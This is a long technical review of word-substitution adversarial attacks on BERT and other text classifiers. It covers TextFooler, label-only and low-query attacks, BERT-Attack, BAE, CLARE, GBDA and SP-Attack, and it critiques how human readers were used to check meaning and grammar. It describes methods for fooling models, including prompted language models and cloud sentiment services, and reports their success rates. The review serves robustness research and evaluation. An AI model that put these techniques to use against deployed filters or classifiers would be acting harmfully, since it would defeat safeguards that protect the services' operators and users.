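Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The fake news dataset contains long articles labelled real or fake. The MNLI pairs are the "matched" ones, meaning they come from the same genres as the training data. These are the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
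| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI (matched) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

In an MR sentence of average length, 16.7% is about three words. In SNLI, one or two replacements in the second sentence are usually enough. BERT still resisted the attack better than the older models did. The same attack reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 3.1% on MR and a convolutional network's to 0% on IMDB. Fake news was the hardest dataset because the attack could easily make the model classify a real article as fake, but not the reverse.

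TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews against LSTMs and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* later attributed TextFooler's higher success rate to looser constraints rather than a better search.

Most of TextFooler's effect comes from ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR, instead of 11.5%, and stayed at 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. BERT seems to tolerate many synonyms as long as they don't replace the few words its decision depends on.

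Removing the sentence-similarity check made the attack stronger. Accuracy on MR dropped from 11.5% to 6.2%, with fewer words changed and fewer queries, but the average similarity to the source fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In one review that called some computer-animated faces "very expressive", the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the version without the check replaced it with "diction". On SNLI the check made little difference (4.0% with it, 3.6% without). Jin and colleagues note that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in such short texts.

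Jin and colleagues added adversarial examples from the attack to BERT's training data, but this helped only slightly. The resulting model's accuracy under a new attack was 18.7% on MR and 8.3% on SNLI.

### What readers made of the texts

Jin and colleagues asked native English speakers to judge 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI, with two judges for each task. The judges gave the altered text the same label as its source for 92% of the MR texts and 85% of the SNLI texts. They also rated grammar on a five-point scale, where the MR sources averaged 4.22 and the altered versions 4.01. The SNLI averages were 4.50 and 4.27.

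The MR texts came from attacks on the LSTM, not on BERT. Attacks on BERT changed more words (16.7% against 14.9%), so the 92% agreement may be too high for the texts that reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. The SNLI texts did come from attacks on BERT, and the judges' answer changed in about one case in seven. Some of these changes may reflect how hard SNLI is to label. In others, the model was probably right and the attack was wrongly counted as a success.

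Jin and colleagues acknowledge three kinds of error, including wrong word senses and broken grammar. In an example of the first, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Two attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack and BAE, tried to avoid such errors by taking candidates from a language model. In an example of broken grammar, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Part-of-speech checks should prevent this, but "biking" can be a noun, and TextAttack's version explicitly lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

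The third error is more serious because the altered sentence can be good English. The premise that a kid with a red hat is running entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. As with "dress" and "skirt", the swap changes the correct label, here from entailment to neutral, yet the evaluation counts a model that answers "neutral" as fooled. No similarity threshold reliably catches this, because "kid" and "girl" are similar.

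### Attacks that see only the label

TextFooler can't rank words if it has access only to the classifier's labels, because nearly every word would appear unimportant. Many real services, such as social media filters, never show users a confidence score.

Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, got around this by testing parts of a text. The attack splits a review into sentences and has the target model label each one. Suppose a negative review contains two sentences that the model labels positive on their own. The attack adds the negative sentences to these two, singly or in combination, until the model labels the mixture negative. This mixture is usually closer to the decision boundary than the whole review, so replacing a single word with a synonym can change its label. The attack keeps synonyms that do this, even if the label of the full review has not changed yet.

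The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 88.3% to 30.9%. Without the mixtures, accuracy fell only to 63.2%. On MR, BERT went from 90.4% to 42.3%, and Google Cloud's sentiment service from 76.4% to 16.6%, with 110 to 127 queries per text. The number of possible mixtures doubles with every extra sentence, so the method needs much more computation for long texts. Like TextFooler, it also sometimes picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when it replaced "cheap" with "miserly" in "cheap popcorn comedy".

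Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, reversed the direction of the search a few months later. Their attack begins with a bad adversarial text and improves it:

1. It replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes.
2. It puts original words back, one by one, as long as the model still gives the wrong label.
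3. It runs a genetic search over the replacements that remain. Fitness is the similarity to the source, and the search discards any text that the model classifies correctly.

The label is enough for this, because the attack only has to check whether each text is still misclassified. On IMDB, the later steps cut the average share of changed words from 20.1% after the random start to 3.1% in the finished texts.

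Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 7.4% by changing 10.7% of the words, while TextFooler, which has more information about the model's output, reduced it to 11.5% by changing 16.7%. On SNLI, TextFooler left BERT with a slightly lower accuracy (4.0% against 5.2%). Part of the label-only attack's advantage comes from being able to undo changes, which TextFooler never does. The constraints also differ, since the label-only attack maximises similarity but sets no minimum, and rejects only texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

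Human evaluators gave 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the altered SNLI pairs their original label, but some of the examples that Maheshwary and colleagues print are doubtful. In one, the premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence. BERT's prediction changes from entailment to neutral, which is the correct label for the altered pair.

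### Working with a few dozen queries

A genetic search that may run for 100 generations uses many queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, therefore set strict limits of 50, 100 or 150 queries for an MR sentence and 400 to 1,000 for an IMDB review.

Their attack also starts from a random misclassified text, then changes one replaced word at a time. It first scores the proposed text. The score is higher if the text is fluent and close to the source, and if changes at that position have often flipped the label before. The attack compares this score with that of the current text and queries the target model only if it accepts the proposal. It sometimes accepts a lower-scoring text, which helps it avoid getting stuck, and unlike a greedy search, it can return to any of the replaced words.

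With 50 queries per MR sentence, LBA and the four older label-only attacks in the comparison all succeeded against BERT on 90.66% of the texts. Their success rates were identical because all five share the same random start, which alone determines whether they succeed. LBA improved the quality of the adversarial texts, changing 14.0% of the words compared with 21.6% for the best of the other four. With 150 queries, the gap narrowed to 12.1% against 14.4%.

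TextFooler succeeded on only 13.69% of the sentences with 50 queries, but 73.24% with 150. It needs about 20 queries to rank the words in an average MR sentence before it can try a synonym.

Small query budgets make altered texts less likely to keep their original label for human readers. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label texts produced with the middle budget, 100 queries for MR and 700 for IMDB. On average, the volunteers gave LBA's texts the original label 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% on MR, and the rival attacks did worse. In the 2020 genetic attack's own evaluation, its IMDB reviews had kept their label for 96% of readers. Here the figure was 64.4%, because 700 queries were too few to restore most of the original words.

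The volunteers didn't label the unaltered sentences, but GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, compared with 66.2% of LBA's versions from the smallest budget. Much of the confusion must therefore come from the substitutions, and a success rate above 90% on MR counts as successes many texts that no longer clearly express the original opinion.

Guo and colleagues also attacked language models instructed to classify the text. With the smallest budget, the attack succeeded on 89.58% of MR sentences against Llama 2 and 71.68% against a GPT-4o mini model. On Yelp the figures were 63.11% and 50.74%. Fooling the GPT model also required more editing, about a fifth of the words on both datasets. Their showcase example, which fooled Llama 2, changes "top notch" service in a restaurant review to "top buttocks". The review is still obviously positive, but few readers would think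 it was unaltered.

### Building the text on other models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target model by reusing texts that fooled another model, but Jin and colleagues found that such texts transfer only moderately well. BERT still classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that fooled their LSTM correctly. SNLI texts transferred better, and those that fooled BERT reduced the accuracy of ESIM, an LSTM-based model, to 54.6%. Jin and colleagues concluded that texts made against BERT transfer best, but their results support this for only one of the four models where the comparison is possible.

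Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, got much better results by attacking several models at once. To attack BERT, for example, they used two of its relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, together with an LSTM and a convolutional network. Their search tries to lower a weighted sum of the models' margins,

δ = Σₙ wₙ [Mₙ(y) − max Mₙ(y′)],

where Mₙ(y) is the probability that model n gives the correct label and the maximum is over the other labels. A margin is positive while a model is right and negative once the text has fooled it. With two equally weighted models and margins of 0.4 and −0.2, δ is 0.1. The attack repeats the search with four sets of weights, so that the resulting texts don't all depend on the same model's weaknesses.

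Liu and colleagues also changed how the search treats important words. They argue that deleting a word, as TextFooler does, alters the context and so gives a poor estimate of the word's importance. Their attack still uses deletion for a first ranking, but it replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the originals that matter least. It repeats this ten times for each set of weights. It then picks the ten texts that keep the margins low even after further synonym swaps and tries them on the target, succeeding if at least one works.

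| Target | Dataset | SEP-Attack, up to 10 tries | TextFooler, up to 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MR | 70.2% | 47.1% |
| BERT | AG News | 58.8% | 18.8% |
| BERT | Yelp | 93.0% | 14.8% |
| BERT | IMDB | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yelp | 64.1% | not tested |
| Google Cloud | Yelp | 75.3% | not tested |

The comparison on long reviews is unfair to TextFooler because 100 queries are too few for it to finish ranking the words in an average IMDB review. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that runs TextFooler on a group of models and transfers the result. With the same ten tries, that method succeeded against BERT on 12.7% of AG News items and 37.4% of IMDB reviews.

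The carefully varied weights and the final selection step account for little of the improvement. The success rate on AG News was still 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the selection step. Most of the gain probably comes from repeatedly replacing too many words and then restoring some.

The attack also worked against large language models, succeeding on 32% to 42% of AG News items and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. These models, like those that Guo and colleagues attacked, are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Liu and colleagues also counted any change of label as a success, without asking readers whether the original label still applied. This is a large gap in the evidence, given that LBA's texts scored 70.4% with readers on MR.

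## BERT-Attack and BAE: replacement words proposed by a language model

TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours without using the rest of the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", it might replace "poor" with "broke", a synonym for the wrong sense. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this example to argue for taking candidates from BERT, which can use the context to suggest "terrible". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same idea at about the same time. Both attacks need the target model's output scores and keep TextFooler's greedy search through the ranked words, changing mainly the source of the replacements.

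### Four sources of candidates

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) compared sets of candidate replacements for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped", from SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews. The first three rows below give the paper's results, and the last row is invented.

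| Source of candidates | Attack | Candidates for "pie" |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, filtered by a language model | Genetic attack | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| WordNet | PWWS | none |
| HowNet | SememePSO | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate and 55 more |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack, BAE | glass, serving, soap (invented) |

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, used it for their attack, PWWS. For each word, the attack finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most, by an amount ΔPᵢ. It also measures the word's saliency, Sᵢ, which is the drop in probability when an "unknown word" marker takes its place. It then replaces words in descending order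 of

softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ.

TextFooler's ranking depends only on the importance of the original word, but this ranking also considers how well the best replacement works. The replacement's effect usually matters more, because if all saliencies lie between 0 and 1, the softmax gives the most important word at most 2.7 times the weight of the least important.

PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. Crowdworkers classified 93% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. But WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so "funny as hell" became "laughable as hell" in one positive review, and "a great show" became "a big show" in another. The attack can also replace names and similar items with others of the same type that are common in texts with a different label, which is probably how "i gave this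 movie 1/10" became "i gave this movie 7" in a negative review. The network then classified the review as positive, but the substitution had also changed the reviewer's rating.

HowNet describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. SememePSO, an attack Zang and colleagues built on HowNet, lets one word replace another if any sense of the first has the same sememes as any sense of the second. This gives an average of 11 candidates per word on SST-2, compared with about three from WordNet or the embeddings. The attack searches these candidates with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 60 versions of the text and moves each towards its own best earlier version and the best found by the group.

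Having more candidates helps even without the new search. With the same greedy search against BERT on SST-2, the success rate was 56.2% with embeddings, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with HowNet. The full SememePSO attack reached 91.2%. Human readers gave 72% of its altered sentences the original label, compared with 90% for unaltered sentences. HowNet's candidates can also differ in meaning from the original word, as when "cheese" replaces "pie" in a film review without changing the verdict. The method still ignores context when it matches senses.

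A masked language model uses the context and can suggest replacements for words that WordNet lacks. But when it fills the blank in "the ___ dish", the new word doesn't have to be related to pie.

### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack uses the original, pre-trained BERT to attack a copy fine-tuned for a task. It has four steps:

1. It replaces each word in turn with BERT's mask marker and measures how far the target model's score for the correct class falls. It keeps only a set percentage of the words, those with the largest drops.
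2. It runs the pre-trained BERT once on the complete source text and records the K most likely predictions at each position.
3. For each word, starting with the most important, it removes stop words from the predictions. In sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms listed in a dictionary.
4. It tries the remaining candidates as TextFooler does, except that it stops at the first one that changes the label instead of looking for the most similar text.

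In its second step, BERT-Attack leaves the word it is replacing in the text. Given only "I like the ___", BERT could suggest "dog" as readily as "cat". Leaving "cat" in place steers the predictions towards similar words and lets the attack run BERT only once per text.

BERT splits rare words that aren't in its vocabulary into pieces. Suppose it splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and the attack takes K = 10 predictions for each piece. Choosing one prediction per piece gives 10³ = 1,000 combinations. The attack joins each combination into a word and keeps the ten with the lowest perplexity. Skipping split words weakens the attack, leaving BERT with 7.1% accuracy on Yelp instead of 5.1%.

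Li, Ma and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler on fine-tuned BERT models. The first figure in each cell is for BERT-Attack and the second is for TextFooler. In the SNLI and MNLI rows, both attacks changed only the second sentence of each pair.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| Yelp | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
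| AG News | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| Fake news | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 |
| SNLI | 7.4% / 4.0% | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 |
| MNLI (matched) | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 |

BERT-Attack lowers accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler does, but it needs far fewer changes and queries. It does worse than TextFooler when changing the second sentence in SNLI, which averages only eight words and gives BERT little context. When the attacks changed the longer first sentence instead, BERT-Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 16.1% and TextFooler reduced it to 20.8%. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest adding synonym lists for very short texts.

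Three annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB and MNLI. The label most of them chose matched the dataset's label for 91% of the original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, agreement fell from 90% to 70%, and the average grammar score fell from 4.0 to 3.6 out of 5. The annotators didn't rate TextFooler's texts, so these figures don't show which attack preserves meaning better.

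### BAE adds insertions

BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then hides a word and takes BERT's top 50 predictions for the gap. It rejects replacements with a different part of speech, and any text whose Universal Sentence Encoder similarity to the source is below 0.8. It can also insert a predicted word to the left or right of an important word, keeping all the original words.

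Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions of the attack. These are BERT's accuracies on three of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | Replace only | Insert only | Replace or insert | Replace, then insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

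BAE's replacements alone were weaker than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets, so its advantage in success rate against BERT comes mostly from insertions. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions have little effect on a classifier that started from the same network. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack also uses BERT's suggestions against BERT and gets much better results. BAE's stricter checks during the search probably account for part of the difference.

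TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Using only insertions, BAE changed the same sentence to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled both outputs negative, although BAE's additions make the sentence more positive.

Human annotators found BAE's replacements more natural than TextFooler's and more often gave the resulting texts the expected label. Across three sentiment datasets, they gave that label to between 84% and 85% of the texts in which BAE only replaced words, between 79% and 83% of TextFooler's texts, and between 90% and 96% of the originals. When BAE also inserted words after the replacements, the sentence encoder's similarity score rose but the human ratings fell. On one dataset, annotators gave these texts the expected label less often than TextFooler's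 (79.3% against 83.1%).

### Antonyms fit the gap too

BERT can propose a word's antonym as its replacement, because both may fit the sentence. In "The restaurant service was ___", "excellent" fits as well as "terrible". Ordinary word embeddings have the same weakness, but BERT's predictions lack a correction such as counter-fitting. Zang and colleagues had warned that language models would introduce antonyms before BERT-Attack and BAE appeared.

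The search makes the problem worse because it picks the word that most lowers the probability of the original label. Suppose a classifier gives "The restaurant service was poor" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Replacing "poor" with "mediocre" lowers the probability to 0.80, and replacing it with "excellent" lowers it to 0.02. The attack chooses "excellent" and records a success because it keeps the negative label, but the new sentence is positive and the classifier is right.

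BERT-Attack's antonym dictionary blocks some of these swaps, but only in sentiment tasks. Li, Ma and colleagues concede that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original word. BAE relies on the sentence encoder to reject a swap such as "good" for "bad". This safeguard is weak because the encoder is insensitive to antonyms and to synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, according to earlier work cited in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023).

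Fluency and preserved meaning need separate checks, because an attack can change a text's meaning without making it less fluent. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report evidence of this from CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model for fluency and a sentence encoder for similarity. When they removed the similarity threshold on AG News, the average similarity to the source fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but perplexity hardly changed (86.0 to 86.8) and the texts had slightly fewer grammatical errors.

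### From single words to longer edits

CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. It tries all three operations at every position, using a smaller version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to propose the new words. It keeps the best operation for each position and applies them in order, starting with those that affect the target model most. Because it ranks the finished edits, it doesn't prioritise an important word that has no useful replacement.

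On AG News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of the texts and changed 6.1% of the words, compared with 63.4% and 7.9% for BERT-Attack. Crowdworkers also compared CLARE's texts with TextFooler's for 300 news items. They judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the source in 56% of their responses and TextFooler's closer in 16%. But they gave CLARE's texts the official label slightly less often than TextFooler's, 68% of the time against 70%. They gave the original items that label only 71% of the time, so the test had little room to show a difference.

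Inserting a word can change a sentence's meaning. In one MNLI premise, a woman says a magic word "but nothing happened", and in the second sentence she becomes frustrated when the spell doesn't work. CLARE changed the premise to "nothing unexpected happened", so the spell may have worked.

*GLARE* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaces spans of up to three word pieces at once. It uses a version of GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, trained to fill blanks using the text on both sides. The replacement can be up to three pieces longer or shorter than the original span. On Yelp, the attack succeeded on 92.1% of the reviews but changed 56.7% of the words, which is closer to rewriting than to word substitution. Chi and colleagues argue that larger changes make a simple swap from "delicious" to "terrible" less likely. However, a longer replacement can also reverse a review's verdict, and they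 did not ask human readers to check whether this had happened. Their comparison with earlier attacks is unreliable because the results for GLARE's single-word version on AG News are identical to those that the CLARE paper reported for TextFooler.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, which adjusts all positions together. It needs white-box access to the model it optimises against. For a text of n word pieces and a vocabulary of size V, GBDA stores an n × V table, Θ. A softmax turns each row into probabilities for the word piece at that position, and sampling one piece from every row produces a complete text.

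The attack starts with 12 or 15 in the cell for each original piece and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a starting value of 12 gives the original piece a probability of e¹² / (e¹² + 29,999), or 84%, and a value of 15 gives it 99%. The attack then adjusts Θ to minimise the average, over sampled texts, of

margin loss + λ₁ × surprise + λ₂ × (1 − similarity).

The margin loss is high while the target model still scores the correct label highest. Surprise is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model, so it penalises clumsy wording. Similarity compares each source word with its closest match in the new text, using vectors that depend on context. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties. Unlike a fixed threshold, a penalty lets the attack lose some similarity to lower the margin loss.

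During optimisation, GBDA feeds the model a weighted mixture of word vectors, because choosing a discrete word would block the gradient. It adds random noise to the weights to imitate sampling. Afterwards it draws up to 100 texts made of actual words and stops when the model misclassifies one. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 1.8% on IMDB.

The finished distribution can also produce texts for attacking another model. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues optimised it against GPT-2 and then attacked BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, not counting the optimisation against GPT-2. BERT-Attack reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries.

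Some of GBDA's attacks count as successes only because the original label is wrongly assumed to still apply. In one MNLI pair, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value". BERT changed its prediction from contradiction to entailment, which is reasonable because the new sentence makes nearly the opposite claim. The human study didn't test for such errors. It showed annotators an original and an altered text and asked which was altered. They identified GBDA's texts 76% of the time and BAE's 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

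All seven attacks in this section depend on a source text, even those that can change most of it. PWWS, SememePSO, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE edit its words, and GLARE fills gaps in it. GBDA comes closest to composing a text, but it starts from the original words, keeps the same number of word pieces and measures similarity to the source. Much the same method could generate text from scratch if it dropped the similarity penalty and didn't start from the original words. A different extension is to sample a whole new sentence from BERT, which can also start from a source text.

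### Often one word is enough

Wider edits may be unnecessary for many texts. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024, published in *Expert Systems* in 2025), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues counted how many successful attacks on BERT had changed only one word. They accepted only texts with a similarity above 0.8 to the source.

| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: successes with one change | MR: success rate | MR: successes with one change |
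|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

The similarity threshold probably raises these shares, since a text with one change is more likely to meet it. Even so, the same words recurred. For example, adding "online" to business stories repeatedly made BERT classify them as technology news.

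To measure this weakness, Xu and colleagues defined the flip capability of a word w, written κ(w), as the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some word in them. The robustness of a classifier f is then

ρ(f) = 1 − average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

Trying every vocabulary word at every position gave an exact result for BERT, but took 197 hours of GPU time for AG News. An average word could flip BERT's answer on 9.1% of the AG News items and 16.2% of the MR film reviews, giving scores of 90.9% and 83.8%. The calculation includes substitutions that change the meaning or make the text less fluent, so putting "awful" into a favourable review counts as a flip even when the classifier is right to change its answer.

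SP-Attack uses gradients to estimate which words have the highest flip capability. It tries the top 50 words at each position and favours texts that are fluent and similar to the source. By changing a single word, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of MR sentences. Annotators judged that 87% and 93% of its texts kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler.

Xu and colleagues then continued BERT's training with single-word substitutions added to the data. SP-Attack's success rate fell to 33.7% on AG News, but the attack still fooled the retrained model on 61.8% of MR sentences.

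## Human checks of meaning and grammar in substituted text

Most designers of word-substitution attacks tested their own output on small panels of readers. TextFooler had two judges per task, BERT-Attack had three annotators and the genetic attack had 20 volunteers. From 2020, other researchers showed the output of the same attacks to more people and asked harder questions. Many of the altered texts had changed in meaning, contained new grammatical errors or looked suspicious. Some of these researchers concluded that the published success rates were inflated.

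### Four constraints

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues described four groups of rules that an adversarial text may have to satisfy. They illustrated each group with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "a winter's day" |
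| Grammaticality | The text gains no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Programs can check overlap exactly, for example by counting how many characters an attack inserted, deleted or replaced. The other three constraints need human judgement or an approximation of it. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

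A substitution that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label, but not always. If a classifier distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Similar wording, different meaning

Two sentences can be similar but differ in an important part of their meaning, as in "The surgeon removed the left kidney" and "The surgeon removed the right kidney". Jin and colleagues asked their judges whether each altered text was similar to its source, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording favours synonym attacks, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words. A ready-made questionnaire on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service, has the same flaw, because its scale runs up to "Highly Similar".

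Morris and colleagues instead highlighted the differences and asked workers whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 texts that had fooled the classifier. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

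The ratings are noisy, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. They also don't show how much the wording of the question matters, because nobody rated the same texts under both wordings. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack because it uses a sentence encoder. But TextFooler's texts came from attacks on BERT, while the genetic attack's texts came from attacks on an LSTM, so the target model may have contributed to the difference.

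LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "they does" and "can't compares". Across 3,115 texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

Workers also saw a mixture of original and TextFooler-altered MR sentences and judged which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They thought a computer had changed 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals.

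### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints to match human judgement. They used workers' ratings of word pairs to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement. They also generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

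The table compares the TextFooler and TFAdjusted attacks on BERT, with TextFooler's figure first in each pair. The last column gives TFAdjusted's success rate without the word-similarity threshold.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Success rate | Success without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% / 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% / 5.3% | 74.6% |
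| MR | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% / 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% / 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% / 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold therefore accounts for most of the drop in success rate. Removing the sentence threshold raises success rates only to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar check raises them by less than two percentage points. Workers also found TFAdjusted's output harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time on MR.

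Morris and colleagues raised the word threshold from 0.5, which TextAttack also uses for TextFooler, although the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. A cosine threshold of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between two word vectors, 0.7 allows up to 46 degrees, and 0.9 allows up to 26.

The genetic attack limits distance rather than cosine, but for vectors of length 1 the two are equivalent:

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

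The genetic attack's distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75 if it applies to the squared distance, or 0.875 if it applies to the distance itself. Morris and colleagues give 0.75. Either way, the genetic attack sets a stricter limit on individual word substitutions than TextFooler does.

This difference in constraints explains why TextFooler had reported more successes. Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on MR under identical constraints. With TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the sentences and the greedy search on 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,000 sentences. The genetic search used more than 40 times as many queries as the greedy search.

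TextFooler also owed many of its successes to comparing each new text with the previous version instead of the source. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the attack compare each text with the source, without changing the thresholds. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. When they removed the sentence check, the rates were 88.8% and 91.4%, so the original check had blocked very little.

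### Why unsuitable words get through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced many of the bad substitutions to the candidate sets. They started with 4,140 texts that PWWS had produced in attacks on BERT on AG News. PWWS accepts WordNet synonyms for any sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a reasonable replacement for "recommend", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense.

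Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each replaced word. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the sense the word had in its sentence (16.2% according to a table in their appendix). About three quarters were synonyms for a different sense.

Other sources of candidates contain even fewer synonyms. For words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each of three sources and classified them with WordNet. These are the average numbers per set of 30:

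| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

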